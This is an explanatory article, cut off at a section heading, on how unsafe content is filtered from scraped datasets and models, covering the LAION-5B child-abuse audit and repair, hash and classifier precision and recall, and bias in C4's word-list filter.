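# Filtering unsafe content from web-scraped datasets and pretrained models before release

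## What is released, what is filtered, and how filters are measured

Data filtering means removing unwanted items from a collection of text or images before anyone publishes it or trains an artificial intelligence model on it. The largest collections are scraped datasets, which are made by a program that visits public web pages and saves what it finds. That includes illegal photographs, abuse, people's home addresses and, in scientific papers, knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Nobody can read billions of pages, so developers use automated filters, which miss some unwanted items and remove some that should be kept. People disagree mainly about how many errors of each kind a filter makes and whether a check at some later point would work better.

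### From the web to a released model

Many text datasets start from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies part of the public web about once a month and gives the copies away. Its October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. Raw pages make poor training material, and most of the work of building a dataset is cutting them down.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how many documents remained after almost every step of preparing training data for a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 web crawls made between 2013 and 2024. They removed 2.3 billion (0.9%) for having banned words in their web addresses. Rules about length, symbols, repetition and language reduced the total to 38.7 billion, and removing duplicates reduced it to 9.7 billion. Only the address check has much to do with safety. The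 other steps remove short, garbled or repeated pages because they make a worse model. The team drew a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the remaining documents and other sources, such as academic papers.

The model then learns to predict the next token across that mix. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. The developer then either publishes the model's files or runs the model on its own servers.

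Unsafe content can be removed or blocked at several stages. Dataset builders can filter a dataset before publishing it, so everyone who downloads it gets the filtered version. A model developer can filter it again before training, but this doesn't help anyone else who uses the same dataset. After training the model, the developer can add a post-training safeguard, a change to the model that makes it refuse certain requests or makes harmful knowledge hard to use. During use, a deployment filter can check each request and output.

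A gap in a data filter is expensive to fix properly after training, whereas a developer can change a deployment filter overnight. The rule-based cleaning for Olmo 3 cost about $11,300 in rented computing, while training and evaluating the larger of the two models took about 56 days and cost an estimated $2.75 million. Late checks can be bypassed, however. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that skilled attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. It describes developers layering safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does not defeat the whole system.

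### Two aims

People may filter data to avoid distributing harmful material or to keep a model from learning to produce it. Discussions of filtering often confuse these goals, even though success means something different for each.

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is illegal to hold in most countries, and every further copy of an image harms the person in it. A filter that leaves a hundred such images in a dataset has failed to prevent their distribution, even if a model trained on billions of pictures would learn nothing measurable from those hundred. Distribution can be measured by counting the items that remain, but measuring what a model learns requires training one and testing what it can do. This is slower and much more expensive, and many datasets are released without any such test.

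Removing unsafe content from a dataset and preventing a model from generating it are separate aims, and a filter can achieve one without the other. Even if a team removes every abusive image from a dataset, an image generator trained on the rest has still seen adult nudity and ordinary pictures of children, and may be able to combine them to produce abusive images. If a company filters only its private copy of a public dataset, its model may be clean, but the public copy is unchanged. Link datasets such as LAION-5B contain image addresses and captions but no images, so deleting an entry leaves the picture on the website that hosts it.

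The balance between the aims depends on the type of content. Dual-use knowledge, which is technical knowledge with both legitimate and dangerous uses, is close to the opposite of CSAM. A virology paper is legal, public and useful to nearly all its readers. Leaving it out of a dataset protects nobody directly, and the reason to do so is that a model might help someone misuse it. Harmful text, such as threats, slurs and pornography, is also mostly legal, and developers remove it mainly because of its effect on the model's later output. Personal data falls under both aims, since a published list of phone numbers is itself an intrusion and a model may memorise and repeat the numbers.

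### Hashes, lists and classifiers

Nearly all filters use one or more of three tools.

**Hash matching** compares files using hashes, which are short codes computed from each file. Identical files always have identical hashes. Ettinger and colleagues computed a 128-bit hash of each document's text to find exact copies, and this removed about two thirds of the documents left after the earlier rules. For illegal images, developers compare each file's hash with a list that child-protection organisations have compiled from confirmed images. This lets developers search for the images without holding reference copies.

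An exact hash changes completely if someone crops or re-saves a picture. Perceptual hashes are similar for pictures that look alike, so they catch many altered copies. Near-duplicate text needs a similar method. For Olmo 3, the team broke each document into overlapping runs of five tokens and looked for pairs of documents that shared roughly 80% of their combined distinct runs. Hash matching against a well-kept list seldom raises a false alarm, but even with a better hash, it misses images that nobody has yet reported and confirmed, because they are not on the list.

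**Blocklists** remove items based on words or web addresses. They take little enough compute to run before anything else. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a list of 4.6 million blocked domains and a score for each address, based on suspect words weighted by severity. Ettinger and colleagues took their banned words from RefinedWeb and a later dataset, FineWeb. Anyone who reuses a list also inherits any gaps or unfair entries in it.

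Deciding what counts as a match is the hard part of using a word list, because an offensive string of letters can appear inside an innocent word. *FLUX* (2026) uses separate lists with different matching rules. Words on one list lead to removal wherever they occur in the web address. Words on another must stand alone, set off by punctuation. Words on a third, presumably ones that mean little by themselves, lead to removal only when two of them occur together. On a sample of 10,000 crawl files, the lists removed 3,284 documents, which contained less than 0.1% of the tokens.

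Much personal data has a recognisable format, so developers detect it with patterns instead of word lists. *Dolma* (2024), an open dataset of three trillion tokens, uses pattern matching to mask email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet), and removes any page with six or more of them. The patterns marked 0.05% of the web data for masking and 0.11% for removal. Such patterns miss names and sentences about someone's illness because these have no fixed format.

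**Classifiers** are models that score how likely an item is to belong to a category, such as sexual content. The developer picks a threshold and removes everything that scores above it. Dolma's toxicity classifier was a simple model trained on pairs of neighbouring words from a public set of labelled comments, and it marked about 1% of the web data for removal. Newer pipelines may use a full language model. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes using one to check documents for material that its developers' policy prohibits. Lists are still used, as in *AICC* (2025), a web dataset of 7.3 trillion tokens whose safety step consists of address and keyword blacklists.

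Classifiers can take context into account, but running one on every document takes more compute than checking each document against a blocklist. That is a reason to use the two in sequence. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a blocklist to pick out biology documents, then ran a classifier on them.

### Counting the errors

Two figures describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of unwanted items the filter catches. Precision is the share of removed items that were unwanted. Neither figure means much alone. For example, a filter that removes everything has perfect recall but is useless.

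Suppose a dataset has 1 billion items, of which 1%, or 10 million, are unwanted. A filter with 94% recall catches 9.4 million of them and misses 600,000. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 990 million harmless items, it removes 9.9 million of those. Its precision is then 9.4 divided by 19.3, or only about 49%, which means that slightly more than half of the 19.3 million items it removes are harmless.

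The general rule is short. If *p* is the share of items that are unwanted, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless items wrongly flagged, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Moving the threshold changes *r* and *f* together. How fast they change depends on how far apart the scores of harmless and unwanted items are. The table assumes that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, placed so that the middle row matches the example.

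| Threshold | Recall | Harmless items wrongly flagged | Unwanted items missed | Harmless items removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 100,000 | 49.5 million | 17% |
| Middle | 94% | 1% | 600,000 | 9.9 million | 49% |
| High | 79% | 0.1% | 2.1 million | 990,000 | 89% |

Going from the middle threshold to the low one removes another 500,000 unwanted items and another 39.6 million harmless ones, about 79 harmless items for each unwanted one. Most people would accept that tradeoff for images of child abuse, but probably not for swear words. No threshold is correct in general, and readers need both figures to judge a developer's choice.

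The problem gets worse when unwanted items are rarer. If only one item in a million is unwanted, the filter in the middle row catches 940 of the 1,000 but also removes about 10 million harmless items, more than 10,000 for each unwanted item it catches. This is a good reason to use hashes to find known illegal images, since they raise far fewer false alarms, and to use classifiers only to narrow down what people or other tools will check.

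Precision is easier to measure, because anyone with access to the removed documents can read a sample of them. *mOSCAR* (2024), which describes a multilingual dataset of text and images, reports such a check on its word-based toxicity filter. Native speakers read 1,000 randomly chosen removed documents in English and 1,000 in French, and found 568 with toxic content. It is unclear whether that is 568 out of 1,000 or out of 2,000, so precision was either about 57% or about 28%, and in both cases a large part of what the filter removed was not toxic.

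Recall is harder to measure because it depends on items the filter missed. In the worked example, roughly one in 1,600 of the items left after filtering is unwanted. Someone who read a thousand of them at random would more likely than not find none, and might conclude that the dataset was clean. Developers therefore usually estimate recall on a separate labeled test set, and the estimate is less reliable the less that set resembles the real crawl. Ettinger and colleagues tested a classifier that sorts pages into 24 topics on 20,000 held-out documents. For adult content, its precision was 89% but its recall was only 57.5%. They built the classifier to balance the mix of topics, but if it were used as a safety filter, it would leave more than two fifths of the adult pages in place.

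### Why open weights matter

Users can reach a hosted model only through the developer's servers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone can download, run and change them. The *International AI Safety Report* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed models in late 2025, so some open-weight models are capable and recent.

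A deployment filter on the developer's server sits between the user and the model. The developer can tighten it, watch for abuse and close accounts, but loses these controls over copies of the model that people download. A developer may ship a filter as a separate program alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it. The NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, notes that people with access to the weights can remove content filters and blocklists with far less effort and skill than training a new model would take. It adds that such changes are hard to monitor unless someone uploads the altered model publicly.

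Post-training safeguards are part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets them too, but they have tended to be shallow. O'Brien and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, found that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer could consistently undo them. Filtering the training data also affects the weights. If it works, the model never learns the material, so there is no refusal to undo. Someone can still try to teach it the missing knowledge. How much training that takes has to be tested, and the case for filtering open-weight models depends heavily on the result.

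A developer can't take back a released model or dataset either, because deleting the files from a website doesn't remove the copies people already have. The developer can only try to persuade people to stop using them. The handbook of NeurIPS (2026), one of the main machine-learning conferences, tells authors to stop using datasets that their creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise them. That may influence researchers who want to publish, but it doesn't constrain anyone else.

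### What one conference asks of authors

NeurIPS (2021) introduced a checklist on reproducibility, ethics and social impact that covers what researchers must disclose when they release data or models. Authors must complete it and attach it to their papers, and a paper without it faces rejection before review.

In item 11 ("Safeguards") of the author template, NeurIPS (2026) asks whether the paper describes "safeguards that have been put in place for responsible release of data or models" with a high risk of misuse, such as language models, image generators and scraped datasets. The conference's online guidelines are a little narrower. The question there mentions only models, and a note underneath adds scraped datasets.

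Authors answer yes, no or N/A and add a sentence or two of justification. N/A means the paper poses no such risks. A "no" with a proper reason is acceptable and generally not grounds for rejection. Safeguards suggested in the notes for risky models include usage guidelines, restricted access or safety filters. For scraped datasets, authors should describe "how they avoided releasing unsafe images". According to the notes, effective safeguards are difficult to provide and "many papers do not require this", but authors should make a best-faith effort.

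That is a modest demand, since the item does not require recall, precision, or a count of what a filter removed. Its note on scraped data mentions images but not text, although under the conference's separate code of ethics, authors should limit the exposure of personal information. Enforcement is also light. Under NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023), ethics review exists mainly to give authors feedback, and rejection is reserved for rare and gross violations. Requirements for dataset papers are now somewhat stricter. For its 2026 track on evaluations and datasets, NeurIPS (2026) requires a machine-readable file that records, among other things, how the authors created a dataset and its limitations.

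Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), for example, built a system that searches the web for topics on which language models do badly and turns the text it finds into test questions. They planned to release the resulting dataset, which they describe in *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*. Under Safeguards in the checklist they answered N/A, which by the conference's definition means that the paper poses no such risk. Their justification reads more like a yes, since they wrote that they had applied safety and privacy filters to all the data they collected and that anything they released would have to pass those filters. They did not name the filters, report how much the filters removed or estimate how much the filters missed. A benchmark of this kind is a fairly low-risk release, and their two-sentence justification left little room for detail, but researchers releasing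 a much riskier dataset could give the same answer in the same words.

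## LAION-5B: illegal images in a public index of image links

LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B in 2022 so that researchers outside a few large companies could train models on pictures and their captions. The dataset's English part alone was more than 20 times larger than any other public English dataset of its kind. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator with open weights, trained it on parts of LAION-5B. In December 2023, the Stanford researcher David Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the dataset contained links to photographs of child sexual abuse.

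### How LAION built the index

*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of 5.85 billion image links. Each entry holds an image's web address, caption and dimensions, along with a few scores. To train on the images, users have to run a program that downloads them. About 2.32 billion of the captions are in English and 2.26 billion in other languages. The remaining 1.27 billion, often names of products or places, are too short or vague to assign to a language.

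The captions are alt-text, a description that a web page can include for people who cannot see an image. The team found images with alt-text through Common Crawl's archive and downloaded them. They removed captions shorter than five characters, image files smaller than 5 kilobytes, and images that were redundant, too large or possibly malicious.

Most of the cutting came from a single comparison. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, turns a picture or a piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. A picture and a caption that belong together get embeddings that point in similar directions. If **u** is the embedding of the picture and **v** that of the caption, then

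similarity = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|),

which is the cosine of the angle between them. The team dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26. This removed around 90% of some 50 billion images. A photograph of an ant with the caption "fruit" would fail the test, but an abusive photograph with an accurate caption would pass. As with Olmo 3, the step that removed the most data had almost nothing to do with safety.

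### What the team removed and what it only tagged

Schuhmann and colleagues tried to remove illegal images, again using CLIP embeddings, but the body of their paper describes this step in only one sentence. Thiel explained it at more length in an interview, Hendrix's *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023). The team had listed keywords for unwanted content and used a model to check whether each picture matched them. Thiel thought some keywords were sensible but others were not, such as "underaged", a legal concept that an image model can hardly recognise. He believed LAION could have filtered out every known abuse image while assembling the dataset if it had consulted a child-protection organisation.

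LAION's own people said at the time that they had tried to remove illegal images but that there was "no guarantee all of them are out", according to a remark from the group's public chat server reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

Sexual or offensive material that was legal stayed in the dataset, with tags. One classifier gave each image an NSFW ("not safe for work") score between 0 and 1 for sexual content. It marked 3% of the images, or roughly 176 million. A second classifier, Q16, looked for other inappropriate content, such as violence or degradation.

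Schuhmann and colleagues tagged such content and kept it because researchers need examples to build better filters, and because people use the dataset for different tasks and can each decide what to leave out. Their other reasons were that the classifiers make mistakes and that cultures disagree about what is offensive. The team asked developers to state which tagged subsets they had trained on, and recommended the dataset for academic research only.

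That policy is reasonable for a researcher studying hateful imagery, but it protects nobody if the next developer ignores the tags. According to Thiel, the first Stable Diffusion models were trained on a broad cross-section of the dataset that included ordinary images of children and everything marked as NSFW.

In 2021 Abeba Birhane, Vinay Uday Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe examined LAION-400M, an earlier collection of 400 million image-text pairs, and found pornography, depictions of rape, and racist slurs and stereotypes. Schuhmann and colleagues cite their work among the findings that led to better tagging in LAION-5B.

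Birhane and Prabhu, with three other researchers, returned to the subject in 2023 with *Into the LAION's Den*. They ran a hate speech classifier on captions from LAION-400M and the English part of LAION-5B, and found that the share scoring above a threshold was nearly 12% higher in the larger dataset. The rise is modest, and two datasets are too few to establish a trend. More relevant to filtering, they also found that removing entries by NSFW score left some hateful captions behind, because the score is computed only from the image.

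### The Stanford audit

Thiel was chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of online services. He began investigating the dataset in September 2023, after someone outside the group reported suspicious entries and could not get anyone to act. None of the entries in that first sample matched a known abuse image, but Thiel went on to work out how to search the dataset properly.

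Most institutions in the United States may not legally view such images, even to verify them, according to the AI Incident Database. He therefore relied on PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches the picture at a web address and compares its perceptual hash with the hashes of known abuse images. He could not check every entry, because PhotoDNA by default accepted about five requests a second, and at that rate 5.85 billion addresses would have taken about 37 years.

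So Thiel first used LAION's own tags to narrow the search. He picked entries that the NSFW classifier had scored highest, or whose captions contained suspicious words, and sent their URLs to PhotoDNA. Microsoft's servers fetched the images, so Stanford's didn't have to. When PhotoDNA reported a match, Thiel passed the URL to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose analysts are allowed to view such images. They rejected false matches, sorted the rest by type of abuse, and noted cases where they could not judge the person's age.

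Thiel then used the confirmed images as starting points for a wider search. He used the embeddings to find the entries closest in theme to each one, a technique called nearest-neighbour search. He needed C3P's checks first because an unrelated image among the starting points would have sent the search in the wrong direction. The search produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates, which he also ran through PhotoDNA.

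For candidates that PhotoDNA did not match, Thiel used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, that estimates whether a picture shows abuse even if the picture is not already known. He sent the highest-scoring images to C3P. Finally, he compared exact hashes in the dataset's metadata with a database of known images from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports. This was his crudest method because it finds only unaltered files, but the dataset was large enough that it still found a number of images.

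The audit found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. The validated instances make up only one in 5.8 million entries, but anyone who had downloaded the full set of pictures would have had the illegal ones too.

Both counts are lower bounds. About 30% of the addresses that Thiel checked no longer worked, and he expected abuse images to disappear faster than ordinary ones. If they had disappeared at the same rate, the original number would have been about 43% higher than the number still online, which fits his estimate of 30 to 50%. He also checked only the entries that his searches brought up, and he could not classify some pictures because the person's age was unclear. He told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the true figure could be two to five times what he found. Thiel knew the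 data well, but this is a guess that nobody has tested.

The dead links also limit what the audit can show about trained models. A developer who downloaded the pictures in 2022 may have trained on images that were gone by the time Thiel looked. In a passage that 404 Media quotes, Thiel wrote that the illegal images in the dataset probably had some influence beyond the model's ability to combine adult sexual content with images of children, but he did not conclude that they were the main reason Stable Diffusion could produce abusive pictures. He also wrote that repeated copies were a particular problem because they reinforced the likeness of specific victims.

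### Withdrawal and repair

LAION took LAION-5B and LAION-400M offline on 19 December 2023 and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. In its account of the repair, LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. It argues that researchers should warn the maker of a dataset first, as they would with a security flaw. The complaint is partly justified, since LAION could have taken the links offline sooner if it had been told earlier.

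Publishing a corrected version was difficult because platforms that host datasets keep a record of every change. Deleting only the illegal entries would, in effect, have created a public list of where to find them. Thiel told Hendrix that he had begun the project hoping to find the images and get them removed, but that this problem led him to think the dataset needed a much larger reworking.

LAION could check the dataset for known abuse images without opening any links, because it had computed exact hashes of the original pictures in March 2023. It had made those hashes so that users could tell whether someone had swapped the picture at an address after the dataset came out. It could compare them with lists of known abuse images from C3P, the British hotline Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), and Thiel.

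| Supplier | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches add up to 2,861, but LAION reports removing 2,236 links, presumably because some images were on more than one list. The two hotlines can account for at most 1,147 of these, so at least 1,089, or nearly half, must have come from Thiel's list alone. LAION recommends that other dataset builders obtain hash lists from organisations such as IWF and C3P. This is good advice, but for LAION-5B, the hotlines' 16.2 million hashes would have left almost half of the removed links in place. Finding the others required an audit that searched for similar images and used perceptual hashes.

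In August 2024 LAION released the result as Re-LAION-5B, in two versions. Both leave out the 2,236 links. The "research" version also omits about 65 million entries whose NSFW score was above 0.95 and whose text also triggered a keyword filter. LAION chose 0.95 because the matched abuse images had scores at or above it. The "research-safe" version lowers the threshold to 0.45 to exclude most sexual content, which removes about 176 million entries, 3% of the original. Users of either version must state their affiliation and agree to use the data for research.

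These larger removals also kept the public change record from exposing which links led to abuse images. Someone with an old copy can compare it with Re-LAION-5B and delete everything missing from the new version, but the abuse links are mixed in with tens of millions of other deleted entries.

Photographs of children can invade their privacy without being illegal. Hye Jung Han of Human Rights Watch sent LAION 399 links to pictures that might expose private information about children. LAION says it could confirm this for only some of them but removed every match as a precaution. No filter in the repair would have caught these pictures, because a family snapshot is not on any list of abuse images and should get a low NSFW score. Someone has to find such pictures by looking, and Han's 399 links are what one organisation reported from a dataset of billions of links.

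### An upper limit and a lower bound

LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper limit, while Thiel called his smaller count a lower bound. They disagree partly because they were counting different things. LAION was estimating how many links still led to abuse images known to its partners. It had not opened any of the links it removed, but it expected many to be dead because hotlines work to have such images taken down. Thiel had validated 1,008 as live, and LAION inferred that the other 1,228 were probably dead. The figure of 2,236 is a fair upper limit on how many of the links LAION matched still led to known abuse images.

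The evidence does not support LAION's further claim that its number refutes claims of many thousands of links. LAION matched exact hashes, which miss altered copies of known images. Of the 3,114 hashes that Thiel supplied, 1,400 had no match, and LAION does not explain why. Images that nobody had reported by July 2024 could not be on a list. Thiel's total of suspected images, 3,226, is higher than LAION's ceiling. Whether a link was dead in 2024 also does not affect what a model learned from it in 2022.

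It seems that at least a few thousand links in LAION-5B once led to abuse images, and that Re-LAION-5B does not contain the ones that three parties could identify by exact hash. This is an improvement on the original, and LAION is careful in most places to promise only that known material has been removed.

### Old copies, trained models and the law

The repair only helps people who download the new version. LAION can only urge owners of old copies to run the comparison. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* describes this as a general difficulty with open datasets, since no central authority holds the data. The researchers also reported the images to NCMEC and C3P, which can help with old copies too, because every copy of a link stops working if the website takes down the picture.

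Cleaning the dataset had no effect on existing models, which Thiel thought caused most of the harm. He estimated that there were thousands of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, many of them altered to produce explicit content. When he spoke to Hendrix, ten days after LAION's withdrawal, he knew of no platform that had removed any of them. A case study by Thorn for the Partnership on AI (2024) found that models built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular means of generating abuse images in dark-web communities almost a year later.

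The law also keeps the number of auditors small. Someone who suspects that a dataset contains abuse images is not allowed to search for them, and a person who comes across one may have to report it. Thiel could do his audit only because Microsoft, Thorn, NCMEC and C3P each did a part that he could not do himself. The law is unclear even for people who hold illegal files by accident. Thiel said this is because legislators had platforms and deliberate collectors in mind, not a research group with a thousand illegal files among billions. People who fear liability may delete a dataset, but they may also avoid examining it in the first place.

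### Open and closed datasets

LAION defends its approach by arguing that outsiders can inspect and correct a dataset only if they can see it. Thiel agreed with much of this. He told Hendrix that his audit was possible only because the makers of Stable Diffusion had been open about their training material, and that he suspected other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees. He wanted more transparency about training data but did not want to end open models.

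Like LAION, Amazon scanned a very large amount of public web data, but it kept the data to itself. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of suspected abuse images while preparing to train its models. The story, published in Malaysia by The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), said NCMEC had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, up from 67,000 the year before, and that the vast majority came from Amazon. Amazon had removed the images before training, but its reports contained so little about where the images came from that an NCMEC official called the reports "inactionable". Amazon replied that it did not have the details.

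Amazon later said, in its transparency report for 2025, that it had filed 1,098,047 reports about images and videos from the public web, and that its reviewers had then found 99.6% of them to be false positives. The remaining 4,376 were confirmed as abuse material. Amazon withdrew the other 1,093,671 reports and gave NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed ones, the kind of information it had earlier said it lacked.

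Amazon used hash matching, which normally raises few false alarms, but only about one flag in 250 was correct. Its spokesperson had told Bloomberg that the company deliberately set an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything. An exact hash has no threshold, so Amazon presumably used perceptual hashes and accepted very loose matches. False alarms do little harm to a company that only wants clean training data, because losing a million harmless pictures out of billions makes no difference to a model. But they burdened NCMEC, which received a million reports that it could not use, nearly all of them wrong.

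Outsiders could not have found Amazon's mistake because they had neither the images nor the tool, and for some time the published record suggested that the company had found a vast amount of abuse material. LAION and Thiel disagreed by a factor of perhaps two or three, and both could point to the same dataset. Amazon's number fell by a factor of 250, and the only support for the change was its own reviewers' account. Other companies have disclosed even less. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had found and reported some suspected material in training data, Anthropic said that it had reported none, and Meta did not say whether it had found any.

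Still, LAION's argument covers only the detection of errors. Amazon removed the suspected images before training and did not publish the dataset. LAION's openness let Thiel find the links, but by then people had been downloading the dataset and training models on it for more than a year. Publishing a dataset makes its errors easier to correct but also lets them spread further beforehand. The best approach would be to check a dataset against hash lists before publishing it and then let outsiders audit it, which is close to what LAION has now done with Re-LAION-5B.

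### Images that no list contains

Hash lists always lag behind new abuse images, and AI generators now add to their number. Only classifiers can flag new images automatically, but their developers have published little about how well they work.

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI (2026) released a classifier for abuse images with a model card, a document that describes how a model was built and tested. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes the card as the first for such a classifier. ROOST makes free safety software and was a partner in the launch, so it has an interest in the tool's success. OpenAI trained and evaluated the classifier with NCMEC's help, on restricted data from past cases. Organisations can use the classifier for free if they can show that they have a way to review and report flagged images.

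The published results come mostly from images that people uploaded to online services. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, which would make each flag about twice as likely to be correct. Reviewers at one early partner, the image-generation company fal, checked the flags in which the classifier was most confident and confirmed 72% as new abuse material. Another partner, SafetyKit, found that the tool caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. The 72% measures precision and the 90% measures recall, and they come from different companies and different kinds of images, so they cannot be combined to describe the classifier's overall accuracy.

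Recall also differs between groups of children. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. They note that this gap would leave Black children less protected if the test images resemble real ones. They add that other developers may do no better, since none has published comparable figures. The card also reports weaker results for the youngest children, according to ROOST, and OpenAI had not yet tested the classifier on video.

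ROOST presents the tool as an aid for services that accept uploads or let people generate and edit images. Thorn explicitly offers its own classifier for finding new abuse images in training datasets as well. In an account of its safety measures that predates the new classifier, OpenAI (2025) says it filters abuse material from its training data.

Screening a scraped dataset is harder than screening uploads to a service that offenders are known to use, because abuse images are much rarer in the dataset. If LAION-5B held 2,236 of them, a classifier that caught 90% and wrongly flagged one harmless image in a thousand would find about 2,000 abuse images and flag 5.85 million harmless ones, or roughly 2,900 for each correct flag. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need about eight working years. A developer could delete all the flagged entries without reviewing them, which would remove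 only 0.1% of the dataset, but then nobody would report the real abuse images or try to have them taken down. Thiel kept the number of flagged images manageable by using Thorn's classifier only on candidates that his earlier searches had found.

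## C4: word lists and classifiers for harmful text

Nobody can list all harmful text the way hotlines list known abuse images, because people disagree about which passages do harm and anyone can write new ones. Many builders of text datasets therefore started with a cruder tool, a list of offensive words. The best-known case is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers led by Colin Raffel made from Common Crawl and used to train the language model T5.

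### One word removes the page

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes how C4 was built from Common Crawl's April 2019 archive, which held 1.1 billion pages in English. Google's scripts deleted lines that had fewer than three words or did not end in a punctuation mark. They then dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, pages with placeholder text, and pages to which a language detector gave less than a 99% probability of being English.

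The scripts also dropped every page that contained any word on a public list, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Its makers wanted to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions, where a false alarm does almost no harm, whereas in C4 it removes a whole page.

Google released the scripts for building C4 but not the finished dataset, and running them cost thousands of dollars. Dodge and colleagues ran them and put three versions of the dataset online, including one that used every filter except the word list.

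| Version | Pages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages before cleaning | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All steps except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| C4 | 365 million | 156 billion |

The list removed 30 million pages. These were 7.6% of the pages that had passed the other steps, but they held 21% of the tokens. They averaged about 1,400 tokens each, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed. This is partly because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word. If each word on a page has a chance *q* of being on the list, independently of the others, a page of *n* words survives with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. When *q* is one in 10,000, about 96% of 400-word pages survive but only 61% of 5,000-word pages. The list is therefore more likely to remove novels and court judgments than short posts that are just as offensive per word.

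The list includes the word "sex", so the rule removes a page that explains contraception to teenagers as well as a pornographic one. It may also remove a page in African American English because the writer uses a slur that Black speakers have reclaimed. Dodge and colleagues point out that the same word is less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one, but a word list takes no account of who is writing. The rule may keep an essay that argues in polite language that some ethnic group is criminal by nature, because the essay contains no listed word.

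### What the list removed from C4

Dodge and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 removed pages and used software to sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Although pornography is the list's most obvious target, only 16 of the groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. The remaining 69% of removals were not necessarily mistakes, since a page about politics can be full of slurs.

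The team also searched for 22 kinds of words that refer to gender, sexual orientation, race or religion, and measured how strongly each was associated with removal. Words for sexual orientation, such as "gay", "lesbian" and "heterosexual", had the strongest association. The researchers then read a sample of 50 removed pages. They judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual, and several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. The sample is very small, and most of the removals in it were correct. But if those shares hold across C4, the list also removed a lot of ordinary writing about gay people.

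The largest differences were between dialects. Dodge and colleagues assigned each page to its most likely variety of English, without trying to guess who had written it. They used a model that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets and US census data.

| Variety of English | Pages removed by the word list | Share of pages in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
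| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The word list was nearly seven times as likely to remove a page in African American English as one in White-aligned English. Still, the list explains only a small part of how rare the dialect is in C4. About 256,000 pages in C4, or 0.07%, are in African American English. If those are the 58% that survived the list, there were about 440,000 before it ran, or roughly one page in 900. Most of the scarcity must come from the crawl, the earlier cleaning steps, or a dialect model that was trained on tweets and may misjudge web pages. Some of the gap in removal rates could also reflect what the pages were about, since the rates do not separate dialect from subject.

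Dodge and colleagues concluded that dataset builders should not use word blocklists. They expected models trained on the filtered text to work worse for groups whose writing is missing from it, though they did not train models to test this.

They also found a bias that no word list could remove. They asked a version of T5 294,000 questions, such as which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. The model tended to link "Jewish" with good qualities and "Arab" with bad ones. In C4 itself, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". This match does not prove that C4 caused the model's bias. A gap like this can build up over many pages that are individually unobjectionable, so a filter that checks one page at a time will miss it.

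### Address lists and learned classifiers

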